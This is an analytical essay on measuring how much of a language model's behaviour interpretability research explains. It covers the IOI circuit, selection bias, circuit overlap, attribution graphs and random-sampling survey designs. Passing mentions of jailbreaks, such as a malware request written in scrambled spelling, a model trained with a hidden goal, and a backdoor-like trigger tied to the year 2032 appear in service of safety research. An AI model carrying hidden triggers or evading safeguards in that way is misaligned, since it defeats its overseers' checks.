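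To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They measured the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This was 3.56 in the full model, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The circuit alone kept 87% of the logarithm.

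The 87% covers only the choice between the two names, because the averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs running and unexplained, although the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

By a rough calculation, choosing between the two names supplies about 8% of the model's gain over the word-frequency baseline on this token. Most of the rest comes from predicting that a name is due and identifying which names are available. On average, the model gives the right name a probability of 49% and the other about 1.4%. A model that split the same total evenly would give each name about 25%, and its penalty would be 1.38 instead of 0.71, a difference of 0.67. If the baseline gives "Mary" a probability of one in 10,000, its penalty is 9.2 and the model's total gain is 8.5.

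The sentences are also unusual. Wang and colleagues generated them from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. For ordinary text to match, it has to mention two people, mention one of them again as the giver, and continue with the other's name. Suppose this happens once in every 10,000 tokens, or roughly every 25 pages, which is probably an overestimate. Even a perfect explanation of these predictions would add 0.01 percentage points to the understood share, weighted by tokens. The true contribution could be larger, because some of the heads also affect other predictions. Two of them are induction heads, which help continue any sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

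Even close to the templates, the explanation has gaps. The post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that, across all nine million sentences that fit one group of the original templates, the model failed on a noticeable fraction of the names, including Lisa. The explanation also fails when both names occur twice, as when a remark about Mary's good day comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. The three-step procedure would discard both names and have nothing to output, yet GPT-2 small still prefers the right name about 77% of the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuit keeps working on some prompts where the published procedure should fail, using all the same heads with some extra connections. Wang and colleagues seem to have found the right heads, but their description of what the heads do is too simple.

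### Tractable cases and missing failures

Wang and colleagues say they chose the task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". That is sensible for a first target, but it makes their success weak evidence about behaviours without an obvious algorithm. Later researchers often return to the same task because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three reasons for using IOI: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare with. Keeping a consistent tone through a long letter has none of these advantages, so researchers are unlikely to choose it as a benchmark.

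Failed attempts mostly go unrecorded. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, AI researchers seldom publish negative results. Journals often reject them, other researchers rarely cite them, and writing them up takes time away from other work. If a team tries to explain 20 behaviours, succeeds with 3 and publishes only those, readers see 3 successes in 3 attempts.

Published successes can also be wrong. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) notes that only about 36% of 100 psychology studies and 11 of 53 landmark cancer studies held up when other researchers repeated them. These rates can't be applied to interpretability, but they show how unreliable a published record can be when it leaves out most failures.

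A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng shows how much damage selection can do. Suppose a model has N behaviours and researchers study n of them. Let G be 1 for a behaviour that current methods could explain and 0 for any other, and let R be 1 for a behaviour that somebody studies and 0 for the rest. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proves that

error of the sample share = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

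where ρ is the correlation between R and G over all N behaviours, and σ is the standard deviation of G. For a true share p, σ is √(p(1 − p)).

The proof starts from the share of explicable behaviours in the sample, which is the average of RG divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by the average of R. The average of R is f = n/N. The covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and G, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. The result is exact and does not assume random sampling.

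Suppose a model has 1,000,000 behaviours and current methods could explain 10% of them. Researchers study 100, and the correlation between being studied and being explicable is 0.005, which most people would call negligible. The ratio of unstudied to studied behaviours is 9,999, and its square root is almost exactly 100. The standard deviation of explicability, σ, is 0.3. The error is therefore 0.005 × 100 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, so 25% of the studied behaviours are explicable, compared with 10% of all the model's behaviours.

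The correlation looks less negligible when expressed as researchers' choices of what to study. They picked 25 of the 100,000 explicable behaviours and 75 of the other 900,000, so an explicable behaviour was three times as likely to be studied. That preference seems modest for people who are looking for something they can explain. If they publish only the 25 successes, the published success rate is 100%, even though only 25 of the million behaviours, or 0.0025%, have been explained.

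### Why more hand-picked cases do not help

Statisticians usually deal with an uncertain estimate by collecting more data. In this example, more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain, as long as researchers stay three times as likely to choose an explicable behaviour:

| Behaviours studied | Share explicable in the sample | Usual 95% margin of error | Correlation ρ | Equally accurate random sample |
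|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | ±8.5 points | 0.005 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 25% | ±2.7 points | 0.016 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 25% | ±0.8 points | 0.05 | 4 |

The last column holds because a random sample of four has a standard error of 15 points, the same size as the bias. Meng writes that "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". With 10,000 studies, for example, the usual formula would put the share between about 24% and 26%, far from the true 10%.

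If the correlation stayed at 0.005 as the sample grew to 10,000, the error would fall to 1.5 points. But that would require researchers to become much less selective, choosing explicable behaviours only about 17% more often than others. Bias also shrinks when a sample covers nearly everything, but nobody studying language models is close to such coverage. The blog post *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) gives the example of a 99% sample, which would be almost free of error even with somewhat biased selection.

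The correlation can't be calculated from the case studies either, because R is 1 for all of them. Pollsters have the same problem until the election, but interpretability has no equivalent of an election result. After the 2016 US presidential election, Meng used a large survey to estimate the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it, and got about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

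A random sample of 100 behaviours would estimate the fraction with a standard error of only 3 percentage points. Researchers have no list of behaviours to sample from, but they can sample prompts. They can also report how often they fail, and Anthropic has at least done this by publishing its success rate on prompts.

### Six tasks with much of the same machinery

Even setting selection aside, adding up the known circuits makes sense only if each circuit is a different part of the model.

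Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks in five models. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a colour-copying question and two sets of science questions. For each prompt, an automatic method estimated how much each component affected the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components kept on at least half of its 1,000 prompts. Li and Subramani did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and again with single neurons.

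| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Part of one prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of the larger components are stable, but removing the "addition circuit" harms other tasks about as much as removing those tasks' own circuits. Circuits made of neurons matter mainly for their own task, but they contain very little of what the model uses on any one prompt. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, and these behaved much like the neurons.

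Adding up the sizes of circuits for different tasks would count many components more than once. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. If two circuits with this overlap have 100 components each, they share about 72 and together cover about 128, whereas adding their sizes gives 200. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

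The choice of method mattered even more than the choice of task. When Li and Subramani scored the components with a second method, the resulting circuit for a task overlapped by only 0.23 with the first method's circuit for the same task. The 0.7-point gap also rose to 5.4 points, still far below the figure for neurons.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that much of the IOI circuit in a larger GPT-2 also serves a task about the colours of objects, and argued that findings from one task can carry over to another. If so, explaining one circuit helps researchers explain the next. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions. Two tasks can share a component simply because the model needs it for almost everything, in which case finding it in the circuit reveals little about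 how the model does either task.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit, and several circuits for one mechanism

Most circuit studies build a set of prompts for a task, average each connection's importance over the prompts and report a single circuit. This procedure returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts in a completely different way.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated the problem by mixing two unrelated tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: addition and entity binding, in which the model has to identify which object is in which box. Their faithfulness score is 1 if a circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component ablated. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

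| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two separate ones. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who saw only the bottom row could easily mistake the mixed circuit for a single mechanism that the model uses for both tasks.

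A single task can contain the same kind of mixture. Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four tasks by changing details such as the wording or the number of people in the sentence. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on other versions of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs across three models, each circuit worked on the other's version. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. For IOI the figures were 3, 14 and 4. "The IOI circuit" may therefore be several mechanisms, depending on which sentences count as IOI.

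The opposite mistake is also possible. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They built four sets of prompts from words in different frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and a fifth set that mixed the bands. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each set in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

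Most of the variation between the circuits came from the search itself. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and two from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. The differences also hardly affected what the circuits did. When Makou and colleagues added connections specific to one band to the core that all the circuits shared, accuracy on the other bands improved by 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. In every model but the smallest, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

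Counting different-looking circuits would therefore give up to 15 mechanisms in each model where the evidence points to one. Makou and colleagues' procedure can detect real differences, since it also told apart two rules that relied on different components in small transformers they had trained to follow them.

Both papers test whether two circuits belong to one mechanism by trying each on the other's prompts. This is better than comparing lists of connections, but it leaves many cases open. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits from more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger, not to a separate mechanism. The 86 one-way pairs of Rai and colleagues might have a similar explanation, or they might be different mechanisms that share some parts.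 Depending on how an auditor classifies them, between 7 and 93 of the 136 pairs (5% to 68%) involve different mechanisms. All of this uncertainty carries over to a count that gives each mechanism equal weight.

### Published circuits under stricter tests

Counting also assumes that the published circuits are right. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) re-tested six benchmark circuits. Two are synthetic. A compiler turned a known program into the weights of each transformer, so the correct circuit is certain. Researchers discovered the other four in trained models. Besides IOI and induction, these are "docstring", which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and "greater-than", which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

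Shi and colleagues set three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round.
- Independence: after the removal of the circuit, the scores of what is left should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than most connections added at random.

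| Circuit | Found in | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, the only full language model in the set, failed every test. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without making either circuit less faithful.

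These tests are so demanding that a circuit can fail all three and still be mostly right. The IOI and greater-than circuits matched the full model better than random subnetworks containing 90% of its connections, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Passes also need some caution, because passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

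Wang and colleagues had already found a weakness in their circuit. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. The circuit passed this test for randomly chosen sets of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the preference for the right name differed by up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, almost as much as the full model's original preference of 3.56. Redundancy is one reason complete circuits are hard to find. When they removed all the name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

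An auditor could therefore give the IOI explanation a score of 0.87 for its faithfulness, or zero for failing every strict test.

### What a single success can establish

Case studies are much better at proving that something exists, which takes only one example. Wang and colleagues showed that a language model trained on ordinary text contains a mechanism that people can largely follow, which was far from obvious beforehand. They also found components that few people would have thought to look for. Some attention heads pass on the position of a word instead of the word itself, some do little until others fail, and some make the right answer less likely.

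The circuit identifies the giver by detecting a repeated name, so Wang and colleagues also predicted, correctly, that repeating the recipient's name would confuse the model. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when an extra sentence repeated the recipient's name, compared with 0.4% when it repeated the giver's. They acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, but the result is still evidence that the explanation is at least partly right.

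Researchers can also learn about other models from a case study. Wang and colleagues compare their circuit to a model organism in biology, such as a fruit fly, which scientists study closely in the hope that the results hold more widely. Merullo and colleagues found the IOI circuit again in a larger GPT-2. But in a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that most directly affected the answer behaved in more complicated ways than the name movers.

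A success shows that a method can work. The IOI study showed that researchers can trace a prediction backwards through the attention heads of a small model when the sentences are built from templates and the model has to choose between two names. To find out how often the method works, researchers would have to apply it to behaviours they had not hand-picked and count the failures.

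## Drawing prompts at random and tracing each one

To count failures fairly, researchers need a method they can apply to any prompt, including those that seem too hard to trace. The best-developed candidate is the attribution graph, which maps how a model produced one particular token. Much current work builds on the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

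### From a prompt to a graph

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph to find out whether the model first identifies the state as Texas.

Most of the work comes before anybody chooses a prompt. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it reads, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. It does this with a few active features from a very large dictionary. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. If x(l) is the input at layer l, the feature activations a(l) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(l) are

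a(l) = JumpReLU(W(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ D(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

where JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Small errors add up from layer to layer, so its output often differs from the original model's. In an 18-layer test model, the top predictions matched on only half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position, as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the vectors between layers, at the values they had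 on that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes guarantee the match.

With those parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a constant weight. These effects are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the logits, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs, so a researcher cannot trace an influence back past them.

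The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An algorithm prunes it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, typically removing about nine-tenths of the nodes. A researcher then labels each remaining feature by reading text that activates it, and groups similar features into "supernodes". In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

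Finally, the researcher tests the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones made Haiku answer "Sacramento".

Other tests give messier results. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one pathway for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. They usually tried an intervention at several layers and kept the layer with the largest effect, which makes a prediction easier to confirm. In a broader check, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72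 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers downstream.

### Two scores for a graph

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, spell out the formulas. Let A(v,u) be the direct effect of node u on node v. Dividing its size by the total size of all effects on v gives

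Â(v,u) = |A(v,u)| / Σ |A(v,u′)|, summed over all nodes u′

so the inputs to each node add up to 1. Multiplying these shares along a path and adding up all paths gives the total influence, B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …. For the output logit t,

replacement score = Σ B(t,e), summed over the prompt's tokens e

completeness score = Σ B(t,v) f(v) / Σ B(t,v), summed over the features and the logit

where f(v) is the share of node v's direct input that does not come from error nodes, and the logit itself has a weight of 1. The replacement score is thus the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without any contribution from an error node. The completeness score is the average share of direct input that is free of error, with more weight on influential nodes.

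The completeness and replacement scores can differ widely on the same graph. Suppose one token activates a chain of three features that leads to the logit, and each feature and the logit get 10% of their input from error nodes. Completeness is 0.90, but replacement is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, because the 10% loss compounds over four links.

*Circuit Tracing* gives scores for an example prompt, first with a cross-layer transcoder and then with a simpler method that uses a separate transcoder for each layer. Zhuo and colleagues averaged scores over 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for training transcoders, gives approximate scores for two small models.

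| Source | Model | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 18-layer model | 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, separate layers | 18-layer model | 1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Not comparable | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, best method | Qwen3-8B-Base | 100 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

A feature counts in full towards both scores even if nobody can say what it does, so 0.902 does not mean "90% understood". *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph made from all of a model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because nothing is left over for error nodes. Adding more active features can also raise the score. Of the four transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues tested, the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, which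 they attribute to its larger number of active features. On one prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, pruning lowered completeness from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27, so the graphs that are small enough to read leave out more.

Bigger dictionaries shrink the error nodes, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the dictionary cut the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend held far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

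### The quarter of prompts that gave insight

In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues wrote that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they added that the share is hard to quantify precisely.

The researchers who developed the method also chose the prompts, traced them and judged the results. Their statement includes no list or count of the prompts and no definition of "satisfying". Without a count, nobody can calculate a margin of error. A count would not remove the selection bias, which could go in either direction. The researchers may have preferred prompts they expected to work, which would raise the rate. But they also tried jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and a model trained to have a hidden goal. These were probably harder than average, which would lower the rate.

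Even if the prompts had been a random sample, the understood share would be less than a quarter, because Lindsey and colleagues say that their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even in the successful cases. If the satisfying graphs had an average score eᵢ of 0.2 and the others scored zero, U would be 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%. The 0.2 is invented, and the published simplified diagrams don't provide a better figure. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of a prediction these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic.

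The limitations that the two papers describe are more useful than the percentage, because they show which prompts a random sample would have trouble with:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The graph omits why attention heads attend where they do | A text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain how the model picked out that word. |
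| Error nodes dominate | Haiku refuses a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. |
| The cause is a feature that stayed inactive | Haiku makes up an answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" features. By default the graph shows only active features. |
| Features are too specific | Twelve prompts all lead to the word "during", but no single feature is active on all twelve. |
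| The transcoder takes a different route | A chain of "Copenhagen" features across many layers becomes a single early feature, which may hide steps that the model really performs. |

A failed trace can also be ambiguous. Haiku seemed to plan its rhymes in advance in about half of the poems Lindsey and colleagues investigated. In the others, either the transcoder lacked features for the planned words or the model had not planned. A survey that recorded only "no planning found" would not distinguish between these two cases.

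### Adding attention to the graphs

Anthropic researchers soon worked on the first of these problems. A head decides where to attend by calculating a score for each pair of positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split this score into contributions from pairs of features. If q is the vector at the position that is looking and k is the vector at the position it might attend to, the score is qᵀMk for a fixed matrix M. Sparse autoencoders approximate q as Σ aᵢuᵢ and k as Σ bⱼvⱼ, where u and v are feature directions and a and b are their activations. Multiplying out gives

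score = Σ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢᵀMvⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

and each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features draws the head's attention. A second calculation shows which heads are responsible for each edge of the graph.

For the "Aunt Sally" text, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" in the input to 3% to 10% of the heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. For a multiple-choice question, the method showed that the heads that retrieve the letter attend to features marking the correct answer, which the original graph had missed.

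This fills the biggest gap in the first graphs, but the new graphs use autoencoders instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for one specific prompt. Where a head attends also depends on the scores of all positions, and a high score for "Sally" doesn't explain why other words scored lower. The examples were first attempts on selected prompts, so they can't be used to update the figure of a quarter.

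### Automating the reading of graphs

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that labelling and grouping one graph's features by hand can take one to two hours. They had a language model do it instead, for about 5 cents on a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents on a denser one. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate state or country. For two of the other three, a person could find the right features in the graph, and for the third they were absent.

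That test favoured the method, because Patel and colleagues knew which step to look for. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The team also ran the method on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, had another language model pick out the ten most promising graphs, and judged two of those interesting. They were looking for surprises and did not check whether the other 998 graphs were correct, so the result should not be read as a success rate of 0.2%.

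Automatic descriptions seem about as good as human ones on familiar examples. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on eight groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured how well a reader of each description could predict what the group responded to and how it affected the output. The average correlation for inputs was 0.77 with the automatic descriptions and 0.78 with the human ones. For outputs, it was 0.81 with the automatic descriptions and 0.65 with the human ones.

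Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules to group and label features by how they respond to a few specially written prompts, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". In early results on two "capitals" circuits, the reduced graphs averaged 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, compared with about 0.71 and 0.90 for the full graphs. These scores depend almost entirely on which features the method keeps. Regrouping the same features at random would barely change them, so they do not test the labels. Birardi and Paulo later tested the labels with 45,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and report that the labelled groups had the predicted effect in all four factual domains they tried.

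In the most informative test, Khan, Kohli and colleagues gave language model agents 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanations were already known (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, June 2026). The agents were given the 163 components that mattered and had to work out what each one did by forming a hypothesis and writing code to test it.

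| Model running the agent | Right category for a component | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right overall task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores look better than they are, because there were only five categories and an agent that always chose the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The stronger agents usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but then failed to test them properly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model.

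Newer models would probably do better, and automation could make it feasible to survey thousands of prompts. People would still have to check a random sample of the results to correct for the agents' mistakes.

### What to draw prompts from

A graph explains one token, so the natural unit for a survey is a position in a text. The surveyor draws positions at random, traces the model's prediction at each one, and reports the share of predictions that the graphs explain. This estimates how much of the model's behaviour is understood, weighted by tokens, but only for the texts the positions were drawn from.

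| Sampling frame | What the result would describe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Ordinary next-token prediction | Many tokens are trivial, and little of the text resembles a chatbot's replies |
| User conversations | What users receive | Access and privacy |
| Agent transcripts | How the model behaves when it uses tools | Each token may depend on thousands of earlier ones |
| Rare dangerous cases | Behaviour under attack or temptation | Nobody has a complete list to draw from |

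For long transcripts, researchers may need a coarser unit than the token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs for whole turns of a conversation. In one test, a request for a sonnet increased the influence of the system prompt's paragraph about poetry, as it should, but by only 0.4 percentage points.

Existing random samples are drawn only from prompts that pass a filter. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model predicted the next token correctly without assigning it a probability close to 1, and if the token was rare and hadn't appeared earlier in the prompt. Patel and colleagues used similar filters on Wikipedia, and only a few percent of candidate positions passed. The filters are sensible for comparing methods, since a graph explaining why the model predicted a comma is rarely interesting. But they exclude every token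 the model gets wrong and much of the simple copying that the first graphs explained badly, so an average over such prompts can't represent the model's behaviour on Wikipedia, let alone in general.

A good way to cover several frames is to treat each as a stratum, draw positions at random within it, and weight the results by the strata's real sizes. Suppose a laboratory draws 100 positions from each of three:

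| Stratum | Share of all tokens | Explained | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 60% | 30 of 100 | 18.0 points |
| Agent transcripts | 39% | 15 of 100 | 5.9 points |
| Adversarial prompts | 1% | 5 of 100 | 0.05 points |

The weighted estimate is 23.9%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Pooling the results without weights would give 50 out of 300, or 16.7%, because the hard adversarial prompts make up a third of the sample. Those prompts barely affect the weighted total, which would rise by only 0.9 points if researchers understood 95 of the 100 instead of 5. The laboratory should therefore also report each stratum separately.

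Each position should preferably come from a different document. If a surveyor draws n positions, m from each document, and results from the same document have a correlation of r, the sample is equivalent to only n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent draws. With five positions from each of 20 documents and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 draws are equivalent to about 45 independent ones.

### Grading the graphs and counting every failure

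The surveyor has to write down the grading rule before anybody sees a graph. Otherwise, a researcher who has spent two hours on a graph will be tempted to count whatever they found as an explanation. The rule should set the time limit, the layers to intervene on and the effect size that counts as success. Lindsey and colleagues did part of this by settling their labels and groups before measuring the interventions.

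The rule also needs a baseline. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. In the Dallas example, anyone who knows American geography can predict, without looking inside the model, that changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" will change the answer to "Sacramento". A stricter rule might have one person write an explanation and another use it to predict the results of ten interventions. The prompt would count as explained only if the second person clearly did better than someone who had seen only the prompt and the model's answer.

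Every position in the sample must appear in the results, including those where error nodes dominated the graph or the software ran out of memory. If 25 of 100 graphs succeed and the team never finishes 10 others, the success rate is between 25% and 35%. Dropping the 10 and reporting 25 out of 90 would assume that unfinished graphs would succeed as often as finished ones, which is unlikely.

Suppose the team finishes all 100 and 25 succeed. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with this result. For a sample share p and n draws, it is

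[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 25 out of 100 it runs from 17.5% to 34.3%. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives a similar answer here but fails at the extremes. With no successes in 100, it gives 0% with no margin of error at all, whereas the Wilson interval runs up to 3.7%.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval | Hours at 1 to 2 per graph |
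|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 11% to 47% | 20 to 40 |
| 25 of 100 | 17.5% to 34.3% | 100 to 200 |
| 100 of 400 | 21% to 29% | 400 to 800 |
| 250 of 1,000 | 22% to 28% | 1,000 to 2,000 |

One researcher could finish a useful survey of 100 prompts in about a month. Going from 400 prompts to 1,000 would narrow the interval by only about 3 points, and the extra time would probably be better spent adding a second stratum or a second grader.

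### Why ordinary text reveals little about rare behaviour

Even a perfect survey of ordinary text would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts. A behaviour with rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never appearing in n independent draws. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a behaviour never appears in n draws, its rate is probably below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

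For 100 prompts the limit is 3%, which is too high if the behaviour is dangerous. To have a 95% chance of including even one case of a one-in-a-million behaviour, a surveyor would have to draw about 3 million prompts. Reading the graphs at an hour each would take about 1,500 years of full-time work. Labelling them automatically at 60 cents each would cost $1.8 million, and somebody would still have to recognise the graph that showed the behaviour. No number of draws would be enough if today's text never contains the trigger, as in Hilton's example of the year 2032.

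Sampling dangerous situations separately can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose one in 10,000 prompts is adversarial, and harmful responses occur only on those. If 100 random adversarial prompts produce no harmful response, the rate among adversarial prompts is probably below 3%, so the rate among all prompts is probably below 3 in a million. Getting the same limit by sampling from all prompts would take about a million draws.

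This saving depends on knowing which kinds of prompt are dangerous. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* proposes testing explanations on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, and "glitch tokens", which are rare tokens that set off strange behaviour. These would make good strata, but a collection of jailbreaks contains only those that somebody has already invented, so a random sample from it represents only that collection. The tools may also work worst on these prompts. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the graph for the scrambled malware request consisted mostly of error nodes because the request was so unlike typical prompts. If so, a transcoder trained on ordinary text would be a poor guide to it.

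## Drawing neurons and features at random and testing their descriptions

Neurons are easier to sample than prompts because the full set is known from the architecture. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million neuron poles. In a random draw, a neuron that helps detect the year 2032, as in Hilton's example, is as likely to be selected as any other. Finding out what it does is harder, because researchers usually look at text that activates a neuron, and present-day text might never activate this one.

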